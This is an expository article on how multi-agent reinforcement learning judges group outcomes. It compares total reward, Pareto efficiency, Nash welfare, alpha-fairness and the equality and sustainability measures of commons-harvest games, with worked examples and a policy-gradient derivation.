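# Total Reward and Pareto Efficiency as Objectives in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

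## Total reward, Pareto efficiency and other ways to judge a group's outcome

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number, its reward, and its learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. With a single agent, more reward is better. With several, a change that raises one agent's reward may lower another's, so judging the group's outcome requires a rule for comparing lists of rewards. Researchers in this field mostly add the rewards up. Economists have a more cautious rule, named after Vilfredo Pareto, which counts a change as an improvement only if it makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no such improvement is possible. An outcome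 with the highest possible total reward is always Pareto efficient, but a change that raises the total is not necessarily a Pareto improvement, and an outcome can be Pareto efficient even if one agent gets all the reward.

### Games, returns and social dilemmas

Researchers call a shared environment of this kind a game, even when it represents traffic or a team of robots. The usual formal model is the Markov game, which has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. At every step, all agents act at once, the environment moves to the next state, and each agent receives its reward. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the joint policy is the collection of all agents' policies.

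An agent's return is the reward it accumulates over an episode, or one run of the game. Formal treatments, such as *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one. They also use expected returns, averaged over the chance events in the game and in the agents' own choices. Total reward, also called collective return or utilitarian welfare, is the sum of all agents' returns.

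Games are interesting when the agents' interests partly conflict. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, where two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a version in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent gains by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Both agents then get 1, when they could each have had 3 by cooperating. A game is a social dilemma when, as here, each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

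In Commons Harvest, a widely used test environment, the same conflict plays out over time. Agents walk around an orchard and get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain, and a patch never recovers once the agents have picked all its apples. The agent that picks an apple gets the whole reward for it, but the slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for everyone.

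The definition of a social dilemma can itself depend on total reward. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du et al., 2025) requires that the total always be higher when an agent cooperates than when it defects, that each agent be better off defecting in at least one situation, and that all agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the lone defector's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is raised from 5 to 7, each agent still gains by defecting, and both still prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, to mutual defection, which gives them 1 each. But the game fails the first condition, because one agent's defection against a cooperator now raises the total from 6 to 7. A group that maximizes total reward in this game will therefore leave one agent with nothing. The game still meets the definition that *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi et al.,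 2025) uses for its suite of test environments, which compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors without using their total.

### Total reward as a training signal and as a score

Researchers use total reward in two ways. The first is as a training objective. In common-reward training, every agent receives the group's reward at each step instead of its own. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), for instance, has an "egoist" baseline in which each agent learns from its own reward and a "utilitarian" baseline in which each learns from the group's average. (With a fixed number of agents, the average and the sum rank outcomes identically.) Willis and colleagues allow settings in between, where each agent keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With *n* agents and *s* = 1/*n*, everyone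 receives the average, and the scheme becomes common-reward training.

The sum has a practical advantage that has little to do with ethics. An apple adds one to the total no matter who eats it or who ate the last one, so the group's objective splits into the per-step rewards that standard algorithms need. Most other objectives lack this property. *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2019) gives the example of a resource that has gone to the first of two agents at every step so far, with one step left. The fair choice is to give it to the second agent, but the current state of the environment may not show this, so the right action depends on the history.

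Experimenters also use total reward as a score. After training, they run the agents, record their returns and report the sum, whether or not the agents learned from it. Guo and colleagues report returns for both selfish and common-reward learners. They hold that return alone does not fully capture how agents behave, so they add a count suited to each environment, such as the number of apples left on the map. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) plots collective return beside two other scores, Nash welfare and the return of the poorest agent. The three scores agreed in one of the paper's long Commons Harvest experiments, where a learner with access to the other agents' true rewards kept improving on both collective return and Nash welfare. In one of that learner's settings, the poorest agent also did better than the poorest agent under any of the paper's own methods.

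A flaw in total reward shapes what agents do when they are trained on it, and changes which method researchers judge to be better when they use it for scoring, even if no agent was trained on the sum.

### Pareto efficiency

A Pareto improvement is a change that gives at least one agent a higher return and no agent a lower one. A feasible outcome dominates another outcome if switching to it is a Pareto improvement. A feasible outcome that no other feasible outcome dominates is Pareto-efficient, and the set of all such outcomes is the Pareto frontier. These definitions compare each agent's return only with that agent's own return in other outcomes, whereas adding returns across agents assumes that a point for one agent counts the same as a point for another.

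Take two agents and suppose that only four outcomes are feasible. Nash welfare is here the product of the two returns.

| Outcome | Returns | Total reward | Nash welfare | Lowest return | Pareto status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1) | 10 | 9 | 1 | efficient |
| B | (8, 1) | 9 | 8 | 1 | dominated by A |
| C | (4, 4) | 8 | 16 | 4 | efficient |
| D | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | dominated by A, B and C |

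A and C make up the Pareto frontier. Moving from A to C lowers the first agent's reward by 5, and moving back lowers the second agent's by 3, so Pareto efficiency does not rank one above the other. It does rule out D, which is worse for both agents, and B, where the first agent could get one more point without the second losing any.

Pareto efficiency is a weak criterion. In Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma, it excludes only mutual defection. The frontier contains mutual cooperation at (3, 3), but also (5, 0) and (0, 5), where one agent exploits the other. In a purely competitive game, where the agents' returns always add up to the same constant, one agent can gain only if another loses, so every joint policy is Pareto-efficient, as *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out. Total reward can't distinguish between joint policies in such a game either, since it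 is the same for all of them.

### What a maximal total guarantees

Any joint policy that maximizes total reward over all feasible joint policies is Pareto-efficient. The proof takes a few lines, and it works just as well for a weighted sum

W = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ,

where Rᵢ is the return of agent *i* and every weight wᵢ is greater than zero. Suppose that a joint policy π* maximizes W but that some feasible joint policy π dominates it. Then every agent's return under π is at least as high as under π*, and some agent's return is strictly higher. Multiply each return by its positive weight and add. The sum under π comes out strictly larger than the sum under π*, which contradicts the assumption that π* was the maximizer. Setting all weights to one gives the result for total reward. Agarwal and Aggarwal prove the same thing for any objective that strictly increases whenever a single agent's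 return increases. The strictness matters: if one agent's weight were zero, a gain for that agent would add nothing to W and the contradiction would disappear.

The converse fails, since C is efficient but its total is 8 and A's is 10. Weighting the agents differently can make C score highest. If the second agent's return counts double, for example, C scores 12 and A scores 11. But reweighting does not always work. If there is a fifth feasible outcome E with returns (1, 9), C remains efficient, since neither A nor E is at least as good for both agents. However, for any two weights that sum to one, C scores 4 and the better of A and E scores at least 5, so no weighted sum selects C. If the agents can also toss a fair coin between A and E, each can expect a return of 5 and C is dominated, so the frontier depends on which outcomes count as feasible.

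A more serious limitation is that a dominated outcome can have a higher total than an efficient one. B's total is 9 and C's is 8, but B is dominated and C is efficient. If one group of trained agents ends up at B and another at C, an experimenter comparing totals will report that the first group did better. The theorem does not support that report, because it covers only exact maximizers, and B is not one.

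A policy whose total reward is close to the maximum is also close to Pareto efficient. If its total falls short of the maximum by ε, no Pareto improvement can give any agent more than ε, because no agent loses in a Pareto improvement, so every gain adds to the total, which can rise by at most ε. For example, B falls short by 1, and the first agent gains exactly 1 in the move to A. Using this bound requires knowing the maximum, which nobody knows in a game as complicated as Commons Harvest.

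There is good reason to doubt that learned policies reach the maximum total reward. In common-reward training, an agent observes changes in the group's reward but not how much of each change it caused. Willis and colleagues note that this credit assignment problem can produce "lazy" agents, which contribute little. They measure full cooperation by the total that agents reach under common-reward training, which is a sensible substitute for the true maximum, which they do not have. They say that a rising total in their runs of Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents clean a river, does not show that the policies get the most out of the environment. In Commons Harvest without reward sharing, a lone agent collected more than any group of two to seven agents did in total, although a group can in principle always match a lone agent. Selfish incentives contributed to that shortfall as well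 as poor coordination, so it is weaker evidence about common-reward training than about how far a learned total can fall below what is feasible.

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. In Commons Harvest, it compares agents trained on objectives that give extra weight to agents with low returns against agents trained on total reward with closely related algorithms. The fairness-trained agents seemed to eat slightly more apples in total, and they shared them more equally. If so, the total-reward agents had not found the maximum total. The difference was even smaller in Clean Up, so this is not strong evidence that training for fairness raises the total. Still, it suggests that agents trained on total reward don't necessarily maximize it, and the efficiency guarantee applies only when they do.

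### Nash welfare, the lowest return and alpha-fairness

If Pareto's rule leaves A and C unranked and some people dislike how the sum ranks them, one can use another welfare function, meaning a rule that turns the list of returns into a single number. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) frames the problem as a choice of which function to apply to the agents' expected returns. Two such functions recur throughout the literature.

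Nash welfare is the product of the returns, or their geometric mean, which ranks positive returns in the same order. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) traces it to John Nash's solution to the problem of how two bargainers should divide a gain. Because it multiplies, it falls to zero as soon as any agent gets nothing. The other function is the lowest return, also known as egalitarian, maximin or Rawlsian welfare, which judges an outcome by its worst-off agent alone. Both put C first in the table, with a product of 16 against A's 9 and a lowest return of 4 against 1. (Studies of social dilemmas also report measures of equality and of sustainability, which describe how agents share the reward and when they collect it.)

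The criteria can agree. Murphy discusses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. Mutual swerving has the highest total (12), product (36) and minimum return (6). But it is not a Nash equilibrium, since either driver could get 7 instead of 6 by staying on course while the other swerves.

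Total reward, Nash welfare and the lowest return belong to one family, alpha-fairness, which comes from the study of how to divide bandwidth among the users of a network. Choose a number α of zero or more, pass each agent's return *x* through the function

u(x) = x^(1−α) / (1−α) if α ≠ 1, and u(x) = ln x if α = 1,

and add up the results. At α = 0 the function returns *x* itself, and the sum is total reward. At α = 1 it gives the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which is the logarithm of their product, so the ranking is that of Nash welfare. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of the lowest return. *FairDICE* (2025) uses the same formula to balance the competing objectives of a single learner.

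The slope of u is x^(−α), which is how much a small extra amount counts for an agent that already has *x*. At α = 0, it counts the same for everyone. At α = 1, it counts nine times as much for the agent with 1 in outcome A as for the agent with 9. The preference between A and C flips at α = ½, where A scores 2(√9 + √1) = 8 and C scores 2(√4 + √4) = 8. Ranking A above C therefore amounts to choosing an α below ½. B never overtakes A at any finite α, because u is strictly increasing and the proof above applies.

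That protection disappears in the limit. A, B and D all have a lowest return of 1, so if C were not feasible, D would tie with A and B for maximizing the lowest return, even though both dominate it. Nash welfare has a milder version of the same fault, because once one agent gets zero, the product stays zero however much the others gain.

Negative returns also cause problems for Nash welfare. Murphy writes the prisoner's dilemma in years of prison, so that mutual cooperation gives (−1, −1) and mutual defection gives (−3, −3). The products are 1 and 9, so naively maximizing Nash welfare would favor mutual defection. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming positive rewards and adding a small constant to each expected return, but they acknowledge that the assumption narrows the range of usable environments.

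Some of these objectives are also harder to learn. *DECAF* (2025), a study of fair resource allocation, finds that the lowest return is hard to optimise because it rises only when the worst-off agent improves, so most changes in behaviour produce no signal. Xu and colleagues had a related problem when α was above 1. The weights on well-off agents shrank towards zero, the objective came to depend on the weakest learner, and training became unstable if that learner was stuck. Training a group to raise its lowest return may therefore leave that return lower than training it for another objective would.

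### When every agent receives the same reward

A large part of the field studies fully cooperative games, where the choice among these criteria does not matter. All *n* agents receive the same reward at every step, so they all have the same return R. Total reward is then nR, and the lowest return and the geometric mean (where R is positive) both equal R. One outcome dominates another exactly when its R is higher. Every criterion therefore gives the same ranking, and the Pareto frontier contains only the outcomes with the highest R. Garrido-Merchán observes that this is why cooperative research can state an unambiguous objective. The remaining difficulties are practical, such as credit assignment and getting agents that act separately to settle on the same optimum when there are several.

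Common-reward training also gives the agents in a social dilemma identical training signals. At outcome A, each agent's signal is 10 (or 5, if the experimenter uses the average), but their returns in the game itself are still 9 and 1. Whether this inequality matters depends on what the individual rewards represent. If they track parts of one owner's project, such as the parcels that each of a firm's robots delivers, the owner may reasonably care only about the sum. If each reward is the harvest of a different farm, the farmer with 1 can complain of an inequality that the training signal doesn't reflect.

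## The 2017 commons game and its measures of equality and sustainability

Many studies that report equality and sustainability alongside total reward take these measures from an apple-picking game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), by Perolat, Beattie and colleagues at DeepMind. They adapted the game from laboratory experiments in which people steer figures around a screen and earn money for what they collect. Commons Harvest is a later version. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) still reports all four of the 2017 paper's measures for a version with twelve agents.

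### Apples, beams and independent learners

The map is a grid, and agents earn reward only by picking apples, each worth 1. At every step, an empty growing spot produces a new apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The probability is 10% with more than four apples nearby, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. Reducing the nearby apples from five to two therefore makes regrowth ten times less likely. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

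Agents can also fire a beam, which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target misses the apples it could have picked in that time, and the shooter spends time chasing and aiming. In some of the human experiments, players paid a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues consider the beam more realistic than these fines because it has an effect within the game and not only on the scores.

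Each agent learns independently with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The agent sees only the part of the map around it. It learns only from its own reward, not the group's total, because the purpose is to find out what self-interested learners end up doing. The experiments on territory and inequality described below use twelve such agents.

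That purpose also explains the measures. Researchers can follow a single learner's progress by its return, but Perolat and colleagues hold that no single number can adequately track a group whose members' interests partly conflict. Agents in this game can get better at picking apples while their returns fall, because skilled pickers deplete the apples. Researchers can't tell from a falling total whether the agents are picking badly, have run out of apples or are shooting at each other. This is a good reason to record several numbers when diagnosing a group's behaviour, but it isn't an argument against ranking outcomes by one number, as Nash welfare does. It also doesn't imply that a higher score on each measure is better for the agents.

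### The four formulas

Let *n* be the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode and Rᵢ the return of agent *i*. Efficiency, which the paper also calls the utilitarian measure, is

U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / T,

averaged over episodes. This is total reward per step and, despite the name, not a measure of Pareto efficiency. The paper's wording doesn't match its formula. The text describes efficiency as the sum of all rewards and then as an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps. If twelve agents pick 600 apples in 1,000 steps, the three versions give 600, 50 and 0.6.

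Choosing total or average reward can affect rankings only when group sizes or episode lengths differ. If a thirteenth agent joins and picks 10 apples without affecting the others, the total rises from 600 to 610 but the average falls from 50 to about 47. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) repeats both the wording and the formula, while *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses the average return per agent. Readers therefore can't compare efficiency scores across papers without checking the units.

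Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2n Σᵢ Rᵢ).

The numerator sums the gaps between every pair of agents' returns, counting each pair twice, and the denominator scales this sum by the total return. E is 1 when all returns are equal and 1/*n* when one agent gets everything, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* gives a monopoly a score of 0, but under the 2017 formula the score is close to 0 only in large groups. A score of 0.5 is therefore the worst possible for two agents but middling for twelve.

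Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards:

S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n,

where tᵢ is the average step at which agent *i* receives a positive reward. If agents pick apples at a steady rate throughout a 1,000-step episode, S is about 500. If they pick at a steady rate but exhaust the orchard by step 500, it is about 250.

Peace is the average number of agents in play:

P = (nT − K) / T,

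where K counts the steps that agents spend in time-out, added up over all agents. With twelve agents and 120 hits in an episode, K is 120 × 25 = 3,000 and P is 9. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, divide by *n*T instead, which turns the same result into a share, 0.75.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues tracked all four measures while a group of agents learned on a large open map. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents acted at random at first and gradually learned to head for dense patches. They found no benefit in firing the beam and soon stopped, so peace rose steadily toward its maximum. Total reward was close to the highest it would ever be, but sustainability was already falling.

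Around episode 900 the agents became so good at picking apples that the apples had no time to grow back, and none were left by about the middle of an episode. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they moved at random.

The total began to recover around episode 1,500. Agents learned that removing a competitor when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and they later began to fire the beam when apples were less scarce too. Peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their early levels because fewer agents were picking at any one time and the apples ran down more slowly. A comparison run without the beam supports this explanation. In that run, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability ended up considerably lower.

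The recovery may depend on the learning algorithm. Caftory and colleagues reproduced the pattern with DQN, although they show only one run. When they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), now the more common algorithm, the agents collapsed into over-picking and never recovered under any settings the researchers tried. They suggest this is because PPO learns only from recent behaviour, so once every agent is greedy, it has no other experience to learn from. The third phase is therefore a finding about particular learners and does not show that self-interested agents in general recover from a collapse.

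### Territory and inequality

Perolat and colleagues then tested what happens when one agent can keep the others out, by giving the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to guard a small territory, removing any agent that came in, and picked apples there slowly enough for them to grow back. The other eleven roamed over most of the map and exhausted it. The armed agent collected more apples per episode than the others did. Unlike them, it had a reason to hold back, since any apple it left would probably still be there later.

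In a related experiment, the researchers mixed agents that had learned to use the beam with agents that had not, in varying proportions. Late in training, an agent got a higher return by using the beam whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. However, the average return was highest when seven agents did not use it, and those seven got lower returns than the agents that did. The mixture with the highest total return was therefore unequal, and its higher average does not by itself show that the seven were better off than they would have been if everyone had used the beam.

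To study inequality among agents with the same abilities, the researchers gave all twelve the beam and built four maps based on the same layout of four regions. Two maps had walled regions with a single entrance each, and on one of these, apples grew more densely in one region than in the others. A third map had extra entrances, and the fourth had no inner walls. Equality was lower where entrances were easier to guard. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time.

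When the map's walled regions were equally rich, the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes later lost its lead, but when one region was richer, the other agents never caught up. An equality score for a single episode cannot distinguish these cases. If two agents alternate between returns of (9, 1) and (1, 9), every episode has an equality of 0.6, but both average 5 per episode, which is perfectly equal. The 2017 formula for equality does not specify whether to average the returns over episodes before computing the Gini coefficient or to compute it for each episode and average the results.

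### Equality and the Pareto criterion

The equality measure can fall when an agent gains and nobody loses. In the four-outcome example, moving from B, with returns (8, 1), to A, with (9, 1), gives the first agent one more point without changing the second's return. Equality drops from 1 − 14/36 = 0.611 to 1 − 16/40 = 0.600. The measure also doesn't account for how large the returns are. Outcome D, with returns (1, 1), scores a perfect 1, the same as C with (4, 4), though C is better for both agents. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this point with a more extreme comparison, in which giving every user nothing is as good as giving every user 100 unless fairness includes the Pareto criterion.

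Economists know this conflict between equality and efficiency from the problem of dividing a set of goods. *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* (2018) gives an example with two agents and four items in which the allocation with the lowest Gini index, measured by the agents' own valuations, is not Pareto-efficient. The agents would have to swap two items to reach the only efficient allocation. The conflict disappears if the agents agree on the value of each item, because the total value is then the same however the items are divided. The agents in the commons game value apples equally, but this doesn't remove the conflict, because their behaviour determines how many apples there are.

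Many published results combine a higher total reward with lower equality. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) simulated four valve controllers that draw on a shared water plant. They compared several algorithms, some of which let controllers send each other messages. When all controllers cooperated, one of the messaging algorithms scored higher than the others on total reward and sustainability but lower on equality. Pretorius and colleagues took this as some evidence that its agents coordinated better. Similarly, in *Gossip Agents*, a method that spreads information about agents' reputations raised average return and sustainability in an apple-picking game but lowered equality.

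Such results do not show whether any agent ended up worse off. Moving from B to A and moving from C to A both raise the total and lower equality, but the move from B harms nobody, while the move from C leaves the second agent with one point instead of four. Listing each agent's return under both methods would distinguish the two cases.

There is a simple repair. Multiply the total by the equality measure, and the division by the total cancels:

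(Σᵢ Rᵢ) × E = Σᵢ Rᵢ − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2n).

For two agents, this equals 1.5 times the lower return plus 0.5 times the higher one. For *n* agents, it is a weighted sum of returns in which the *k*-th poorest agent's return has weight (2n − 2k + 1)/n. With twelve agents, giving an extra apple to the poorest raises the score 23 times as much as giving it to the richest. All the weights are positive, so a Pareto improvement always raises the score. Outcomes A, B, C and D now score 6, 5.5, 8 and 2, so A ranks above B and C ranks above D.

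*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) uses this kind of score, called Sen welfare after the economist Amartya Sen. Sen welfare is one of the generalized Gini welfare functions, which sort the returns and give the largest weights to the lowest. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these functions respect Pareto dominance because their weights are positive.

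Caftory and colleagues trained agents on the product of efficiency and equality. Their method compares finished episodes by a chosen measure and trains a model to assign rewards to individual actions so that better episodes receive more reward. When the measure was efficiency alone, equality steadily declined in one of the method's two versions. When it was efficiency times equality, both versions ended with high equality, and efficiency was no lower. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one game with five agents and five runs per setting.

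### When the total is close to zero

The equality formula divides by total reward, so it makes sense only if the total is positive. This was rarely a concern in the 2017 game, because agents could not lose reward. Hughes and colleagues replaced the time-out beam with a fine that subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, so returns can be negative. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* uses the same fine in its version of Commons Harvest.

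Suppose that one agent has picked 20 apples and another 32, and that the first fines the second once. Their returns are 19 and −18, the total is 1, and the equality measure is −17.5. If the second agent had picked 30 apples, its return would be −20, the total would be −1, and the equality measure would be 20.5, above its supposed maximum of 1. With 31 apples, the total would be zero and the measure undefined, although all three outcomes are almost identical for the agents.

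Large losses occur in practice. One learner in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* averaged a total of −1,935 in Commons Harvest, with enormous variation between runs, because its agents kept fining each other. An equality score for such a group would be meaningless. The product of the total and equality avoids this problem because it doesn't require dividing by the total.

### Later is not always better

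Sustainability can change even when agents' undiscounted returns stay the same, because it depends on when they collect rewards. Suppose two agents each pick four apples, either at steps 1 to 4 or at steps 997 to 1,000. Their returns are (4, 4) in both cases, but the later harvest raises sustainability from 2.5 to 998.5. The later harvest is also worse by the agents' training objective, because Perolat and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, which makes an apple 100 steps away worth about 37% of an apple now.

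A Pareto improvement can also lower sustainability. If an agent collects one more apple early in the episode and nothing else changes, its average collection time falls, and so does sustainability. Multiplying by the total helps less here than it did for equality. For a single agent, the number of apples times their average collection time is the sum of the collection times, so one apple at step 1,000 scores more than nine apples at step 100.

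Sustainability also gives every agent the same weight, however little it collects. If one agent picks 99 apples around step 100 and another picks a single apple at step 900, S is 500, as if the harvest had lasted the whole episode, even though the average apple was picked at step 108. An agent that never gets a reward has no collection time, so the experimenter must either leave it out or assign it an arbitrary value.

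The learner with a total of −1,935 had a sustainability of 88, compared with 46 for a selfish baseline whose total was 211. The measure counts only positive rewards, so fines do not affect it. Two other learners in the same experiments both had a sustainability of 195, but the poorest agent averaged 0.6 under one and 8.5 under the other. A low score is still a useful warning that agents may have exhausted the orchard. A steady harvest scores about 500 in a 1,000-step episode, and there is no reason to think a score above that is better.

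Peace has a similar weakness. It is at its maximum when all agents stand idle in an orchard with no apples, and in the 2017 experiment it fell while total reward recovered. An agent's return already reflects the apples it misses during a time-out, so counting the time-out separately makes sense only if removal represents some harm that the rewards leave out, such as an injury.

### Counting apples left and river tiles cleaned

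Other researchers measure behaviour directly. Hughes and colleagues reported how much waste agents removed from the water in Clean Up. In the SocialJax suite, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map in Commons Harvest, the river tiles cleaned in Clean Up, and the gold mined in a game where mining gold takes several agents. These counts help explain the returns. On the open Commons Harvest map, selfish agents left an average of 0.9 apples and had a total return of 67, while agents trained with a common reward left 23.7 apples and had a total return of 420.

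More of the counted behaviour does not always mean a better outcome. Agents with an altruistic setting, which penalizes an agent for taking a large share of the reward, left 37.7 apples on the same map but collected only about 255. Guo and colleagues explain that such agents may leave apples for others to take, and in extreme cases may pick none, which keeps the count high. In Clean Up, agents trained with a common reward cleaned about 110 tiles and reached a total of 970, while agents with the best level of partial reward sharing cleaned slightly fewer, about 107, and reached 1,780.

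The counts also don't show who does the work or who benefits. A hundred clean tiles may be the work of one agent or seven, and any agent, or none, may later eat an apple left on the map. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* partly addresses this by applying the equality formula to labour as well as rewards. Even together, the two scores can miss exploitation. If one of two agents does all the cleaning and the other eats all the apples, the equality scores for labour and reward are both 0.5, the minimum for two agents. Both scores are also 0.5 if one agent does all the cleaning and eats all the apples.

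## Cleanup trained on total reward and on the sum of log returns

Cleanup (also written Clean Up) is a social dilemma that Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018 with five agents. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks in an orchard, but apples grow only if a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in the river. Agents can remove waste, but they get no reward for doing so and cannot pick apples while they are at the river. Each episode in the 2018 version starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow, so a group that never cleans gets no reward.

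Apples grow fastest when pollution is below a lower threshold. Above that, growth slows linearly as pollution rises and stops at an upper threshold, which is 40% in the version that Willis and colleagues used. In that version, at least two agents must clean at the same time to reduce pollution. Guo and colleagues found that apples in the SocialJax version needed at least three cooperators. Once enough others are cleaning, an agent does best by staying in the orchard.

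### Who cleans does not affect the total

Suppose there are two agents and one of them must be at the river at all times. If one agent cleans for the whole episode while the other picks 10 apples, the returns are (0, 10). If they swap places halfway, the returns are (5, 5). Total reward is 10 in both cases, so common-reward training gives the agents no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other. If they pick one apple fewer because of the walk between river and orchard, swapping gives (4.5, 4.5), and the permanent division of labour has the higher total reward. Neither of these outcomes Pareto-dominates the other, because each is better for one agent. Nash welfare is 0 for the permanent division and 20.25 for swapping.

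In one of Willis and colleagues' recordings, an agent trained with reward sharing cleaned full-time. It picked no apples but received a fraction of the reward for every apple the others picked. That fraction is a wage if it is a real payment, but if it exists only in the training signal, the cleaner's own return in the game is still zero.

### From log returns to a weighted gradient

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, a separate paper from the alpha-fairness study by Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, replace the sum of expected returns with the sum of their logarithms. If Vⱼ is agent *j*'s expected return, the objective is

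J = log V₁ + log V₂ + … + log Vₙ.

Network engineers call this objective proportional fairness, and it ranks outcomes the same way Nash welfare does. Doubling any agent's expected return adds the same amount to J, so an increase from 1 apple to 2 counts as much as one from 10 to 20.

Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, estimate how an objective changes with the parameters of a policy and then move the parameters a small step in the direction that raises it. Let θᵢ be the parameters of agent *i*'s policy πᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity inside it, divided by that quantity:

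∇ log Vⱼ = (1/Vⱼ) ∇Vⱼ,

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to θᵢ. The standard policy gradient theorem supplies ∇Vⱼ:

∇Vⱼ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Qⱼ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢₜ | sₜ) ].

Here Qⱼ is agent *j*'s expected return after the agents take joint action aₜ in state sₜ, aᵢₜ is agent *i*'s part of that action, and γ is the discount factor. Moving θᵢ in the direction of the last factor makes agent *i*'s action more likely, so the formula makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them.

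The next step reduces noise. One can subtract from Qⱼ any quantity that does not depend on the action without changing the average, because the probabilities of agent *i*'s actions always sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. Subtracting agent *j*'s expected return from state sₜ leaves the advantage Aⱼ, which measures how much better the joint action was for agent *j* than the policies' average behaviour. Putting the pieces together gives

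∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( A₁/V₁ + A₂/V₂ + … + Aₙ/Vₙ ) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢₜ | sₜ) ].

For total reward, the bracket would contain A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ. The log objective differs only in dividing each Aᵢ by agent i's expected return at the start of the episode. Suppose one agent expects 2 apples and another expects 20, and some action would give the first agent one more apple and the second five fewer. Under total reward, the bracket is 1 − 5 = −4, so training makes the action less likely, whereas under the log objective it is 1/2 − 5/20 = 0.25, so training makes the action more likely.

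Xu and colleagues apply the logarithm to expected returns from each starting position, then average over the positions. A group therefore scores badly if whoever starts near the orchard gets most of the apples, even if every agent starts there equally often. If two agents get returns of (9, 1) from one starting position and (1, 9) from the other, the objective is log 9, compared with log 25 if both agents get 5 from either position.

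Dividing by the return also causes problems when the return is near zero. A full-time cleaner has an expected return of zero, which has no logarithm. Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are positive, but most steps in Cleanup bring no reward. The pseudocode for the simpler of their two algorithms divides directly by a neural network's estimate of the return, so an estimate close to zero would produce a very large update, and a negative estimate would reverse the update's direction.

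### A threshold for altruism

The objective above weights all agents' log returns equally. Xu and colleagues also allow settings between selfishness and full cooperation, in which each agent gives its own log return a weight of 1 and every other agent's a weight *a* between 0 and 1. (They write this weight as α, but it is unrelated to alpha-fairness.) At *a* = 0 each agent maximizes only its own log return, and at *a* = 1 they all maximize J.

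In the prisoner's dilemma, one can calculate how much altruism makes mutual cooperation stable. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, T the payoff of a lone defector and S the payoff of the cooperator it exploits. Cooperating with a cooperator is worth (1 + *a*) log R, and defecting is worth log T + *a* log S. Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium when

*a* ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S).

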